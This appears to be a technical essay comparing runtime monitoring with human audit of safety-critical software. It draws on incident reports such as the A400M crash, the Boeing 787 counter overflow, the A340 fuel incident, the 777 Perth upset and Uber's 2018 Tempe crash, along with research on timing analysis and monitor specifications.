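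These checks depend on a correct baseline. In its comments on the 2018 directive, United Airlines told the FAA that Boeing had reissued a service bulletin to correct the software part numbers for certain groups of 787s. A check built from the earlier issue would have compared those aircraft with the wrong numbers at every start. The baseline must also include approved changes. Boeing asked whether airlines would need special permission to install later versions of the software, and the FAA reworded the directive to accept approved replacements. A start-up check would reject an aircraft with newer, approved software unless the check's list of hashes was also updated.

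### The A400M crash near Seville

An Airbus A400M military transport crashed minutes after taking off from Seville on 9 May 2015, killing four of the six people on board. It was the aircraft's first flight, a production test before delivery to Turkey. Australian Aviation's *Investigators say engines stuck in 'flight idle' on crashed A400M* (2015) quotes Airbus as saying investigators had confirmed that the power of three engines froze after lift-off and did not respond normally to the crew. When the crew set the levers to "flight idle" to reduce power, those engines dropped to idle and stayed there. Only the fourth engine responded to its throttle.

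The fault lay in the configuration of the A400M that crashed. AIN's *Faulty Engine Control Software Caused A400M Crash* (2015) reports that Airbus blamed incorrect installation of the engine-control software during production and found no similar fault on the aircraft it had already delivered. Each engine has its own "torque calibration parameters", which its computer needs to interpret the engine's signals. These parameters were missing on three engines.

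Reuters obtained extracts of the Spanish military investigators' confidential report and described them in *Airbus knew of software vulnerability before A400M crash* (Hepher, 2017). According to the investigators, the first attempt to install the software failed and wiped the data files for three engines, and later uploads did not restore them.

The crew had no way of noticing the problem. According to a safety document cited in the Irish Times' *Spain plane crash may have been due to missing data*, the first warning would come when the aircraft was 120 m in the air. Aircraft commonly hold back some alerts during take-off to avoid distracting the pilots, which might explain the delay until 120 m but not the lack of an alert before the aircraft started moving.

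People had examined this weakness before the crash. Regulators reviewed the warning system in 2014, when new engine software was coming out. They approved it because failure seemed unlikely and the installation procedure included extra checks. Hepher reports that in October of that year, the engine-makers warned Airbus and the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that installation errors could erase engine data and that technicians might get no warning before take-off. The investigators concluded that the precautions taken in response "were not sufficient" and that the warning should have prompted a fuller risk analysis. The engine-makers had worried about human error during installation, but the investigators described the actual loss as technical.

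One person familiar with the project told Reuters that "nobody imagined a problem like this could happen to three engines". Such a failure can seem very unlikely if each engine's data is assumed to be erased independently. With a hypothetical 1-in-1,000 chance of erasure per engine, the chance of losing at least three of the four is about 4 in a billion. But Airbus workers had loaded the software with the same computer system. If one fault in that system can erase several engines' data, the chance of losing three may be nearly as high as the chance of losing one. A reviewer has to find such a shared cause by thinking about the installation process, because it can't be detected by observing four healthy engines.

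A check before take-off would have needed the following:

- Access to the calibration data in each engine's control unit while the aircraft was on the ground.
- A rule that covered the data as well as the program. A hash of the program alone might have matched on all four engines.
- An approved record of the values for each engine, by serial number. In this accident it would have been enough to check that the data existed, but only such a record would reveal that someone had loaded engine 2's calibration into engine 3.
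- A response that kept the aircraft on the ground, such as a cockpit alert before take-off.

Ten days after the crash, Airbus told operators to check the control unit on every engine before the next flight, and to check again whenever they replaced an engine or its control unit, FlightGlobal reported. A computer could easily make the same check at every engine start, and this would very probably have prevented the accident. But somebody first had to decide that the aircraft needed the check, and in 2014 people who knew about the weakness accepted a design without it.

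The investigators also described a dispute over who was allowed to load the engine software, a problem that no start-up check addresses. Airbus workers had installed it with Airbus's equipment, but the engine consortium, Europrop International, maintained that its staff should have done it with Europrop's. Each side claimed authority under a different set of rules, one military and one civil. An auditor who asked who had that authority would have had a fair chance of discovering the disagreement before the flight.

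| Configuration review task | Can an automatic check match it? |
|---|---|
| Compare installed programs and weights with the approved versions | Yes, on every unit and at every start |
| Confirm that unit-specific data is present and belongs to the unit | Yes, if an approved record exists for each unit |
| Confirm that the right programs are running and connected | Yes, if someone has defined the right set for each operating mode |
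| Confirm that the versions work together | Partly; it can look up approved combinations but not judge a new one |
| Confirm that parameter values are correct | Partly; a wrong value can lie within the permitted range |
| Confirm that the program comes from the reviewed source code | Partly; a computer can rebuild it and compare hashes, but before release |
| Decide whether the baseline itself is right | No |
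| Judge whether a change was justified and who had authority to make it | No |

### Supervising time while the system runs

A correct program can still cause an accident if it runs late. A human reviewer checks whether the time limits for the parts add up to the limit for the whole system, and examines the evidence that each part meets its limit. A runtime monitor measures the times directly.

In AUTOSAR's platform, a program reports to a supervisor whenever it reaches certain checkpoints in its code. The supervisor can apply three kinds of check to these reports:

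- Alive supervision counts the reports. A brake controller that runs every 10 ms should report about ten times in 100 ms.
- Deadline supervision measures the time between two checkpoints, such as the start and end of one braking calculation.
- Logical supervision checks the order. The controller must read its sensors before it calculates, and calculate before it sends a command.

Which faults these checks catch depends on the choice of checkpoints and time periods. Suppose the brake controller stalls for the first 80 ms of a 100 ms period and then runs ten times in the remaining 20 ms. Alive supervision counts the expected ten reports, and the other two checks also pass because each calculation is quick and in the right order. But a car at 100 km/h has travelled 2.2 m during the stall without a new brake command. Counting over a shorter period or limiting the time between runs would expose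 the stall. If a program instead hangs halfway through a calculation, a simple deadline check that compares the times of two reports only when the second arrives would never raise an alarm, but the count of reports would soon fall short.

Hegerath and colleagues interviewed nine software architects at ZF, a large German car-parts supplier, and drew up 33 requirements for this kind of platform. Four concern supervision, with one for each kind of check and one for combining them. AUTOSAR's platform meets all four, and the Jazzy release of ROS 2 meets none. AUTOSAR's platform can also respond to a fault by switching to a fail-safe state, but ROS 2 has no central mechanism for this. A ROS 2 developer can add such functions or use an industrial version of the software, but then has to show that the additions work. The requirements come from one company, and the comparison is based on specifications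 and documentation rather than tests of running systems.

ROS 2 ranks ahead on scheduling, however, which determines when programs run. It meets five of the nine requirements, while AUTOSAR's platform meets only two and leaves developers to build the rest on top of the operating system. AUTOSAR's platform is therefore better at detecting that a program ran late than at making it run on time.

### Delay through a chain of programs

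Every program can meet its own deadline while the system responds too slowly. Suppose a car's camera takes a picture every 50 ms, the obstacle detector needs 20 ms per picture, and the brake controller runs every 20 ms and takes 2 ms to produce a command. A pedestrian steps into the road just after the camera has taken a picture. The next picture comes 50 ms later, and the detector finishes processing it at 70 ms. If the brake controller has just started a run, it doesn't read the result until its next run at 90 ms, and it sends its command at 92 ms. By then, a car travelling at 50 km/h has gone 1.3 m.

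That 92 ms is the worst-case reaction time, the longest delay between an event and the first output that takes it into account. Engineers also measure data age, which is how old the input used to produce an output is. In this example, the brake controller may start one last run using the old picture just before the new result arrives at 70 ms, so its command can depend on a picture that is 72 ms old. Engineers limit reaction time so that the car responds promptly to something new, and data age so that it doesn't act on an outdated picture.

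The monitor can trace either quantity only if each message carries the ID or timestamp of the picture it came from. It records when each program receives and sends a message, links the records that belong to the same picture and adds up the delay. If the programs run on different computers, the computers' clocks have to agree. A 5 ms difference between two clocks makes the measured delay 5 ms too long or too short.

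In ROS 2, much of the delay can come from waiting. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (Casini, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard single-threaded scheduler, which collects the tasks that are ready, at most one instance of each, and runs them one after another without interruption. It checks for new tasks only after it has finished them all. It runs timer-driven tasks first and then message-driven tasks, in the order the program registered them.

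Suppose one scheduler handles a 10 ms camera task, a 30 ms laser-scanner task and a 1 ms emergency-stop task, registered in that order. A stop message arrives just after the scheduler has collected the other two tasks, so the message waits 40 ms for them to finish. By then new camera and scanner data has arrived, and both tasks run again before the stop task because they were registered first. This adds another 40 ms, so the stop task finishes 81 ms after its message arrived. Registering it first would cut this to 41 ms.

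A reviewer who understood the scheduler could find this by reading a few lines of code, but a monitor would find it only if a stop message happened to arrive at a bad moment. However, the reviewer's conclusion might no longer hold after an upgrade. This scheduling applies to releases from 2020 until Jazzy, whose developers have moved towards running tasks in order of arrival. An earlier change had already made timer-driven tasks run much later in some cases. An upgrade can therefore change an application's timing without any change to its code, and a monitor would measure the new delays even if nobody read the release notes.

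The newer versions also skip a timer-driven task if it falls too far behind. A deadline check that measures how long each run takes will miss a skipped run, but counting the runs will reveal it.

### Why the longest observed time is not a limit

Ten million runs, none longer than 6 ms, do not prove that a program never needs more than 10 ms, because tests are always a selection of the possible cases. *Before Autonomy Takes Control* (Chur, Santos de Moura and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition of testing as running a program on a finite set of cases from a "usually infinite" range of possibilities. Traces from service are a larger selection, but nobody chose them to include the slowest case.

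Suppose a planner needs 2 ms plus 0.1 ms for each nearby object. The busiest street in the test drives had 40 objects, so the longest observed time was 6 ms. A street outside a football stadium might have 150, and the planner would then take 17 ms. More test drives on ordinary streets would add misleading evidence that 6 ms is the maximum.

Rare coincidences cause similar trouble. If a program is slow only when five independent conditions hold at once, each with a chance of 1 in 100, it will be slow on average once in ten billion runs. A single car running the program every 10 ms would have to drive for about 28,000 hours to expect one slow run. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving at once would have one roughly every three hours.

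Worst-case execution time analysis is meant to find a limit that holds for every run. In its usual form, an analysis tool reads the finished program and works out every path that execution could take. It needs a maximum number of repetitions for each loop, which it can sometimes calculate and otherwise has to get from an engineer. Using a model of the processor, the tool then calculates an upper limit for the time of each short block of instructions. It finds the path with the largest total by maximising

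Σ cᵢxᵢ

where cᵢ is the time limit for block i and xᵢ is the number of times the path runs through it. If the analysis is sound, the longest observed time can't exceed the true maximum, and the true maximum can't exceed the calculated limit.

The planner has no such limit until someone restricts the number of objects it considers. If the code considers at most 80, the limit is 2 + 80 × 0.1 = 10 ms. This solves the timing problem but raises a safety question, because outside the stadium the planner would ignore 70 objects. Someone has to judge whether it will always keep the right 80.

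The program also has to share the processor. When urgent tasks can interrupt less urgent ones, the standard calculation of the longest response time R of a task is

R = C + Σ ⌈R/Tⱼ⌉ Cⱼ

Here C is the task's own worst-case time, and each more urgent task j takes up to Cⱼ and runs every Tⱼ. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. For a planner that needs 20 ms, with a brake task of 2 ms every 10 ms and a sensor task of 5 ms every 20 ms, the calculation starts with R = 20 and repeats until the result stops changing. This gives 20, 29, 36, 38, 38, so the planner always finishes within 38 ms. In tests it may nearly always take less, since the worst case requires all three tasks to become ready at once.

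This formula would give wrong answers for the ROS 2 scheduler, which doesn't let an urgent task interrupt another. Casini and colleagues note that the scheduler's behaviour matched no method researchers had studied before, and that they have been developing new analyses for it since 2019. A reviewer therefore has to check both that the analysis fits the scheduler and that the arithmetic is right.

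Calculated limits can also be too high to be useful. On a processor with several cores, programs compete for memory, and a limit that allows for the worst competition may be far above anything that ever happens. Suppose the calculated limit for the planner is 30 ms, the requirement is 20 ms and the longest observed time is 12 ms. Neither the analysis nor the observations prove that the planner is fast enough. A monitor can help here by stopping any run that reaches 20 ms and switching to a simpler plan prepared in advance. The engineers then have to show only that the switch and the simpler plan are fast enough.

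Execution-time analysis is largely automatic, so the best alternative to a timing monitor is often another program that runs before release. People still have to supply or check the loop limits, the processor model and the deadlines.

### The Boeing 787 generator counter

In 2015, the FAA ordered airlines to switch off the electrical power of every Boeing 787 at regular intervals. According to the Federal Register (2015), each generator control unit contained a software counter that overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which put the unit into a "failsafe mode". If the four main units had started at the same time, they would all stop supplying power at once, in any phase of flight. The aircraft would lose all AC power, and the crew might lose control.

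The FAA did not give the size of the counter, but the figure fits a common design, a signed 32-bit counter that counts hundredths of a second. Such a counter overflows after 2³¹ steps, or about 248.6 days.

The software would have passed alive, deadline and logical supervision for those 248 days, because every cycle ran on time and in the right order. These checks would have given no warning before the failure. Having four units gave no protection either, since they ran the same software and could reach the limit at the same time.

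According to the FAA, Boeing identified the problem during laboratory testing. The FAA did not describe the test, but it need not have taken eight months, because a tester can set the counter to 6,000 steps below its limit and wait one minute. Analysis can be even quicker. A reviewer who knows the counter's size and how often it advances can calculate the time to overflow with one division, and automatic tools can search code for possible overflows. High MC/DC coverage would have helped little, because the instruction that advances the counter first runs within a fraction of a second and counts as covered from then on.

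Once someone knows about such a limit, a program can easily monitor it, for example by displaying a warning when the power has been on for 120 days. The FAA instead required airlines to switch off the power manually at least every 120 days, at an estimated cost of one hour's work and $85 per aircraft each time. Its 2018 directive replaced this routine with corrected software.

Other 787 systems had similar problems. The Department of Transportation's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2016) concerned three flight control modules that might all reset at once after 22 days of continuous power. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) addressed a timing monitor that could itself fail. The aircraft's main data network checks the age of its messages so that old data doesn't pass for current data. After 51 days of continuous power, this check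 could stop working, possibly without anyone noticing. If a network switch also failed, both pilots' displays could show misleading altitude or airspeed. Because a monitor that has stopped working can look the same as one with nothing to report, one remedy is to send it an outdated message from time to time and confirm that it raises an alarm.

| Timing review task | Can a runtime monitor match it? |
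|---|---|
| Confirm that programs run as often as they should and in the right order | Yes, if the checkpoints and counting periods suit the program |
| Confirm that each observed run met its deadline | Yes, for every run rather than a sample |
| Measure the delay from sensor to action | Yes, if messages carry their origin and the clocks agree |
| Find unfavourable scheduling | Partly; only when the bad case occurs |
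| Detect timing changes after an update | Partly; only in situations that have since occurred |
| Establish the longest possible execution or response time | No; this takes analysis, with assumptions that people have checked |
| Find a fault that appears only after months of operation | No, unless someone already knows what to monitor |
| Decide how late is too late | No |

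## Can runtime checks match human review of safety requirements?

A monitor checks a configuration or a response time by comparing a reading with an approved value. Safety requirements seldom come with such a value. Someone has to turn "Keep the engines supplied with fuel" into a rule about particular tanks, pumps and lengths of time before a monitor can check it, and if the rule is poor, the monitor will still apply it.

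Rushby expects little benefit from monitoring software against the detailed requirements its developers have already written, since Level A testing already produces code that nearly always meets them. Such a monitor might detect nothing wrong even during an accident, because the serious faults tend to lie in the requirements or in how the units work together, while each unit still behaves as specified. He would rather monitor rules for the whole system, taken from the hazard analysis and the safety case.

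### The A340's missing fuel warnings

An Airbus A340 landed at Amsterdam in 2005 with empty feed tanks, although it had several fuel monitors. *Report on the incident to Airbus A340-642, registration G-VATL* (Barnett, 2007), written for Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reconstructs the flight partly from the fault memories of the aircraft's computers. Automatic fuel transfer worked until 19:34 UTC. At 19:41, the tank feeding engine 1 fell below 17,200 kg, the level at which fuel should have flowed in from the centre tank. One of the fuel computers correctly calculated that a valve should open, then recorded that the valve had not moved. The engine lost power nearly eight hours later, at about 03:30.

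By 02:58, when the tank was down to 1,000 kg, the crew should have received five warnings. The rules behind those warnings were sensible, but each warning had to pass from the fuel computer in charge to the flight warning computers, and Barnett concludes that this link had most probably failed as well.

A separate backup unit could detect a low tank without relying on the fuel computers. Its signal would have come when the tank held between 704 and 840 kg, which at that night's rate of consumption was more than 20 minutes before the engine stopped. The warning computers ignored the signal because their logic accepted it only if both fuel computers had failed, and one still appeared to be working. A monitor that checked the warning computers against that logic would have found no violation. The investigators recommended changing the logic so that the backup signal always triggers a warning.

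The regulations had a similar gap. European and American rules specifically required a low-fuel warning on small aeroplanes and helicopters, but for large aeroplanes they required only a fuel gauge for each tank and, in general terms, warnings of unsafe conditions. The FAA had proposed a specific rule in 1987 but had withdrawn it in 2002.

Rushby blames faulty requirements, but Barnett also found errors in the fuel computers' software. These errors prevented an internal checking processor from shutting down the faulty computer, which would have let the other one take over.

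Rushby's rule that the fuel pumps should activate at least once per hour would have raised an alarm by about 20:34, seven hours before the engine stopped. However, it might also raise alarms on a healthy flight. The fuel computers top up the engine 1 tank only until the centre tank is empty. The next transfer Barnett describes comes when the engine 1 tank has fallen to 4,000 kg, and on this flight the fall from 17,200 to 4,000 kg took nearly six hours. During such a gap, the hourly rule would raise a false alarm unless the system pumped fuel for another reason, such as balancing the aircraft.

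A better rule might require a transfer to begin within ten minutes if the tank is below 17,200 kg and the centre tank still holds fuel. Only someone who knows the fuel system could write that rule. The monitor would also need its own path to the cockpit, or its alarm could get lost like the others.

The pilots did no better than the monitors. They opened the fuel display six times after the transfers failed and before they lost the engine, for about 12 seconds at most, and noticed nothing. Barnett remarks that humans are poorly suited to routine monitoring. A well-specified monitor would easily have done better than the pilots on this flight.

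### An assumption that a monitor could have checked

In Rushby's account of the 777 incident near Perth, the sensor unit restarted with two faulty accelerometers, one more than its software assumed. The ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007), the official report by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, gives a different sequence:

1. In June 2001, the fifth of the unit's six accelerometers failed and began to give high readings. The unit detected the failure, logged it and stopped using that accelerometer.
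2. The unit restarted whenever someone switched the aircraft's power off and on. Its start-up software did not read the log.
3. On 1 August 2005, the sixth accelerometer failed in flight. The unit correctly excluded it but began using the fifth one again.

The crew noticed the upset about a second later. The aircraft pitched up and climbed about 3,000 feet, while its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots.

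The manufacturers had checked every feature of the navigation software, but neither the tests nor the test requirements included the combination of a high-reading failure, a restart and a second failure. The error had been in every version of the software, but other functions suppressed its effects until a revision in 1998.

This history weakens Rushby's conclusion that nobody could have monitored the assumption directly, because the unit had identified the first broken accelerometer four years earlier. A monitor could have compared the accelerometers in use with those in the log and raised an alarm as soon as the fifth one came back into use. But an engineer who had thought of that rule would probably have corrected the start-up software instead.

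Nobody had to act on the log either. The unit was designed to keep working with some parts broken, and Boeing told the investigators that airlines decided on economic grounds whether to replace it at that stage. *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, a NASA paper on the event, takes its title from a side effect of redundancy, which is that faults can stay hidden longer in a system that can tolerate more of them.

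A cruder check did prevent a more severe upset, according to the ATSB. The main flight computer compared some of the unit's values with those from a backup unit and used the middle value. Boeing had kept this function even though analysis during development had indicated that the errors it guarded against could not occur.

### Writing the assumptions down

Rushby's remedy is to write the steps of the safety case in the form A₁, …, Aₙ, S ⊢ R, with every assumption stated. For the 777's sensor unit, one step might read as follows:

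- A₁: The unit detects every accelerometer failure.
- A₂: After a restart, the unit still excludes every accelerometer that it has logged as failed.
- S: The unit calculates acceleration only from accelerometers that it has not excluded.
- R: The unit never sends out values based on a failed accelerometer.

A monitor can check A₂ by comparing two lists, but it can't check A₁ this way because an undetected failure isn't on any list. At best, it can look for the effects of such a failure, such as a disagreement with the backup unit.

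Writing out the step may be useful even if nobody builds a monitor. A reviewer who reads A₂ might well ask where the unit keeps its log and whether the start-up software reads it. If the model of the design includes restarts, a theorem prover will fail to prove R without A₂.

Some advocates of safety cases follow the philosopher Stephen Toulmin and express doubt by attaching a word such as "presumably" to a claim. Rushby objects that this prevents the use of automated tools. An explicit assumption expresses the same doubt in a form that a prover can use and a monitor can sometimes check. If the assumption is false in flight, it may be right only to log the violation, because the manoeuvre in progress might not depend on that assumption.

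For the remaining assumptions, which nobody thought to write down, Rushby suggests a monitor that learns the system's normal behaviour from tests, for example that one routine always follows another or that a value never exceeds 40. It should learn from tests rather than the code, because a model derived from faulty code would include the fault as normal behaviour. Such a monitor might have flagged the 777's extreme acceleration values. It would also flag any harmless situation that the testers had missed, so Rushby would often just log its alarms and use them to improve the tests.

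Some combinations of faults are so rare that neither tests nor experience will reveal them. In October 2008, an Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down off Western Australia when a limitation in its flight control software coincided with a particular failure of a sensor unit. The ATSB's *In-flight upset* reports only three known cases of that failure in over 128 million hours of operation. A reviewer could still have found the limitation by asking what the software would do with bad data, without predicting how the data would go bad.

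### A requirement with its alarm reversed

Translating even a good English requirement into a formal language can introduce errors. Torens and colleagues present an RTLola monitor for another rule in DO-365. The rule limits the error in the bearing, which is the direction from the drone to another aircraft. The maximum error is 0.8° beyond 14 nautical miles (NM), 1.5° beyond 8 NM, and so on up to 42° beyond 0.5 NM. The monitor's listing is an illustration in a research paper, not flight code.

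For the longest distances, the listing amounts to two instructions:

- If the distance is greater than 14, set "requirement 4" to the answer to "is the bearing error greater than 0.8?"
- Raise the alarm if "requirement 4" is false.

Suppose the other aircraft is 15 NM away and the monitor has the measured bearing error. Here are two cases worked by hand.

| | Error of 0.5° (allowed) | Error of 1.0° (too large) |
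|---|---|---|
| Is the error greater than 0.8°? | No | Yes |
| "Requirement 4" | False | True |
| Alarm | Yes | No |

The bearing rule's alarm appears to be inverted. The rule needs "at most" instead of "greater than", so that its value is true when the system complies, as it is for the ten-second rule in the same listing.

A compiler would accept the reversed comparison because it is valid code. Torens and colleagues argue that a formal language makes requirements unambiguous. This one is unambiguous, but it means the opposite of the English requirement. A compiler should catch a simpler mistake, which is that the listing defines a distance under one name and then uses a slightly different one. It probably wouldn't catch the mixed units. The listing calculates the distance in metres and compares it with limits in nautical miles, but the compiler treats both as 64-bit numbers.

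There is a deeper problem in how the listing obtains the bearing error. It uses this formula:

bearing error = arctan(e / (r − e))

Here r is the distance to the other aircraft and e is the combined position error, 0.2 NM. Torens and colleagues state that the standard's limits come from the same formula. The formula therefore calculates the acceptable error at a given distance, not the actual error. The monitor has no input for the bearing measured by the second sensor. Even with the alarm corrected, the monitor's verdict would depend only on the distance, and would be the same whether the two sensors agreed or reported opposite bearings.

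The formula also fails to reproduce one of the limits.

| Distance | Limit in the requirement | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 14 NM | 0.8° | 0.83° |
| 8 NM | 1.5° | 1.47° |
| 5 NM | 2.4° | 2.39° |
| 2 NM | 6.3° | 6.34° |
| 1 NM | 14° | 14.0° |
| 0.5 NM | 42° | 33.7° |

Torens and colleagues note that the formula is invalid below 1 NM, where the position error is too large for the distance. The 42° presumably comes from somewhere else, and someone would have to find out where before trusting a monitor to enforce it.

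A test that only confirmed that the alarm can sound would miss the reversal. Tests whose expected results came from the formal rule would also miss it, however high their coverage. Either of the two cases above exposes it if the tester takes the expected result from the English sentence. To find the missing measurement, a tester could keep the distance constant and vary the bearing, or a reader could ask which input carries the second sensor's reading. These checks take little expertise, but they require someone to consult the English sentence.

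The paper also contains an error of verification rather than validation. In a sample of the generated code, the arctangent is applied only to the constant 370.4 (the position error in metres) instead of the whole fraction. At 15 NM, that code would return about −1.55, while the formula in the comment above it gives 0.0135. Comparing the code with the specification would reveal this mistake but none of the others, which are in the specification.

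### How often published specifications raise false alarms

*How Good are the Specs?* (Legunsen, Hassan and colleagues, 2016) tested whether existing specifications find real bugs. The specifications were formal rules for using Java's standard library, such as a ban on changing a list while another part of the program is stepping through it. People had written 182 of them, and programs had inferred another 17. The researchers checked for violations of all these rules while running more than 18,000 human-written tests and 2.1 million generated tests on 200 open-source projects.

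In the extended version of the study, *How effective are existing Java API specifications for finding bugs*, the researchers inspected 652 violations of the handwritten rules and found that 83% were false alarms. In a sample of 200 violations of the inferred rules, 98% were false alarms. With the handwritten rules, a developer would thus have to check about six alarms to find one real problem, and with the inferred rules, nearly 50. The monitors were still useful, since the researchers reported 95 bugs, 76 of which developers had fixed or accepted.

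A false alarm here means that the monitor correctly reports a broken rule, but the violation does no harm. The same paper concludes that to be good at finding bugs, a rule must capture the mistakes developers commonly make as well as state the correct use of a library.

These percentages don't predict results for aircraft or cars. The Java rules had to suit any program, whereas engineers can adapt an aircraft's rules to one design and refine them in testing. The study also couldn't measure the share of bugs the rules missed, which may matter more for certification, because nobody had a complete list of the bugs in those 200 projects.

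### Specifications written by language models

Translating requirements by hand is slow and error-prone, so language models are an appealing alternative. *Watchdogs and Oracles* describes work by Cohen and Peled in which a model turns a plain-English description into a monitor through repeated prompting and checking. In other tools, a model suggests properties a program might have, and a conventional analyser tests whether the program has them.

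The second arrangement is safer because the analyser can check each suggestion against the program. But no analyser can check whether a requirement matches what somebody intended. *Watchdogs and Oracles* therefore warns against accepting a model's output without checking it, and lists the need for human vetting as a limitation of this kind of translation.

Models could probably do part of the vetting too. A capable one would very likely find the reversed bearing alarm if asked to work through two cases, and could check every rule in a large specification this way. But the rule that a drone must validate a position "every ten seconds" has two reasonable readings, and someone would still have to ask the rule's writers which one they meant, however good the translation. It would help if the model presented the choice as a concrete case, such as whether a gap of 19.8 seconds should raise an alarm,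 because an engineer can answer that without knowing any formal language.

Using models may also make the specification less independent of the flight code. A model that writes both can repeat the same misreading of a requirement in each, just as one engineer can. The problem could affect many more projects if they all use the same few models.

### Why "is that a pedestrian?" is hard to monitor

The rules so far are about quantities such as a fuel level or a distance. A driverless car gets many of its quantities from neural networks that interpret camera images. People understand the central requirement for these networks, "report every pedestrian", but nobody can write it as a formula over pixels, which is why the car needs the network.

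Even when rules look straightforward, a monitor's violation count needs some interpretation. In *Safety Analysis of Automated Driving Platforms Using Digital Twin Simulation*, Awaad, Elged and colleagues attached a monitor to Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, and ran the software in a simulator. They checked three rules, about following distance, speed and collisions. A normal run of 135 seconds produced no violations. When they changed the code so that Apollo doubled the speed limit, the monitor recorded 227 violations in 120 seconds. The monitor also logged a single collision as many violations because it repeated the check at every step of the simulation.

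The distance rule applies whenever a detector reports a vehicle ahead. Here the detector was part of the simulator, which tracks the position of every vehicle. On a real road, the report would have to come from the car's sensors. If they missed a vehicle, the monitor would have no distance to check and would find no violation.

The safe distance also depends on a judgement about how quickly the car responds. Awaad and colleagues assume a response time of 0.01 seconds, which gives a safe distance of about 9 m when both cars are travelling at 30 km/h. A response time of half a second would increase that to more than 20 m, so a car following at 15 m would violate the rule instead of complying with it.

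Human reviewers can't write a formula that defines a pedestrian either, so they examine how the developers built the network. Under the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2021 guidance on machine learning, developers should record the conditions their training data should cover, make sure the data is correctly labelled, and provide quantified evidence that the network will perform well on new data.

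A monitor has to rely on substitutes for the true values. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, studies a network that keeps an uncrewed aircraft on the centre line of a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the line. The monitor reads various signals once per second, but these "cannot contain ground truth values", so it cannot establish the aircraft's position with certainty. The table lists some of the checks it makes instead, with hypothetical errors that each would miss.

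| Substitute | Rule for the runway system | An error that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible output | The estimates stay within limits, keep changing and don't jump about | A smooth estimate that is always 5 m off |
| Consistency between sensors | At the start, the network's estimate is close to the position from the navigation system | An error that develops later |
| Familiar input | The aircraft is in an area that the training data covered | An unfamiliar object in a familiar area |
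| Image quality | Brightness and blur stay within limits | A clear image that the network misreads |
| Operating conditions | The system runs only on approved runways and between 9:00 and 14:30 | An unusual shadow at noon |

Comparing sensors is probably the strongest of these checks if the sensors tend to fail in different ways. The drone standard DO-365 includes such a comparison, although not for a learned component. According to Torens and colleagues, it requires the broadcast position and the second sensor's reading to agree to within 0.25 NM in distance, 200 feet in altitude and, beyond 1 NM, 45° in bearing. A forged broadcast would have to meet all these limits at once. The comparison is less useful if one cause, such as heavy fog, causes both sensors to fail.

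The restriction on operating hours shows how indirect a substitute can be. The developers had trained the network only on images from 9:00. In simulated afternoon runs, the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, which disrupted the network so badly that the system effectively stopped working. He and Schumann therefore limited the hours. But the time of day only roughly predicts where the shadow falls, which also depends on the season, the latitude and the direction of the runway. He and Schumann also report that performance drops after 14:00, half an hour before the rule stops the system. A reviewer of the training data could have questioned the 9:00 images before the first run, whereas the monitor's rule was added only after a separate analysis had found the problem.

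Once it has a good rule, though, a monitor can apply it while the system is running, whereas a reviewer can only approve it in advance. He and Schumann tested two networks with simulated dirt on the camera lens. The first performed better overall but failed when the dirt covered certain parts of the image. The second was less accurate but also less sensitive to dirt. Their monitor switches to the second network when it detects dirt in one of those critical parts.

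He and Schumann don't report how often their rules detect a failing network or raise false alarms. Both rates matter. For example, if a car takes 20 pictures per second and a check for unfamiliar images wrongly rejects 1% of normal ones, it raises a false alarm every five seconds on average. Waiting for three rejections in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 14 hours if the errors were independent. In practice they won't be, because a low sun that makes one picture look unfamiliar will still be there in the next. The wait also delays every genuine alarm by 100 ms.

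## What does human audit find, and how reliably?

A reviewer could have questioned the runway network's 9:00 training images before the first run, but many reviewers would have missed them. To replace human audit, runtime checks only have to match what actual auditors find, not what an ideal auditor would. But they have to match it across everything auditors examine, and some of that never appears in a running system.

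### What leaves no trace in a running system

Five subjects of human audit produce no events for a monitor to read:

- Missing hazards. An auditor can ask what might go wrong that isn't on the hazard list, whereas a monitor catches a forgotten hazard only by luck.
- The reasoning of the safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, give the example of a drone whose safety case claims that the battery holds enough charge for the flight. The claim fails if the battery monitor is uncalibrated, and a runtime check that uses the same reading would confirm the false claim on every flight.
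- The independence and competence of the staff. An auditor can ask who checked the braking software, what training they had and whether their manager was pressing them to finish.
- Whether people report problems and act on them. The 777's sensor unit logged a broken accelerometer four years before the upset near Perth, and nobody had to do anything about it.
- Whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A monitor can count near misses, but people have to decide how many are too many.

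A program could check some of this by reading the company's records instead of the machine's. It could report, for instance, that 12 safety complaints have been open for more than 30 days. But staff can close a complaint without fixing anything, and the records won't include problems that people were afraid to report.

### Uber's 2018 crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), states that the car approached at 45 mph and detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber's design left emergency braking to the human operator, who was looking down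 towards her phone.

The underlying problem was an overlooked hazard. According to Smart Cities Dive, nobody had programmed the car to react to jaywalkers. The car kept reclassifying the woman and recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, which is about 24 m away at 45 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from that moment, it would have hit her at roughly 18 mph instead of 39.

Runtime checks could have helped a lot here. Uber had switched off its modified Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. A camera was filming the operator, so a program could have sounded an alarm when she looked away for more than a few seconds. A rule to slow down for any object ahead whose label keeps changing might also have helped.

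But no monitor on the car could have revealed why Uber was testing without these protections. The NTSB blamed an inadequate safety culture, including poor risk assessment procedures, weak oversight of operators and a lack of staff with a background in safety management. Fortune (2019) reports that the unit had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan, and that it had cut back to one operator per car less than five months before the crash. An auditor who asked for the safety plan could have discovered much of this.

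Human audit found the failings only after someone had died. As far as the official findings show, no outside auditor with the power to stop the tests did so. The investigators listed insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department among the contributing factors.

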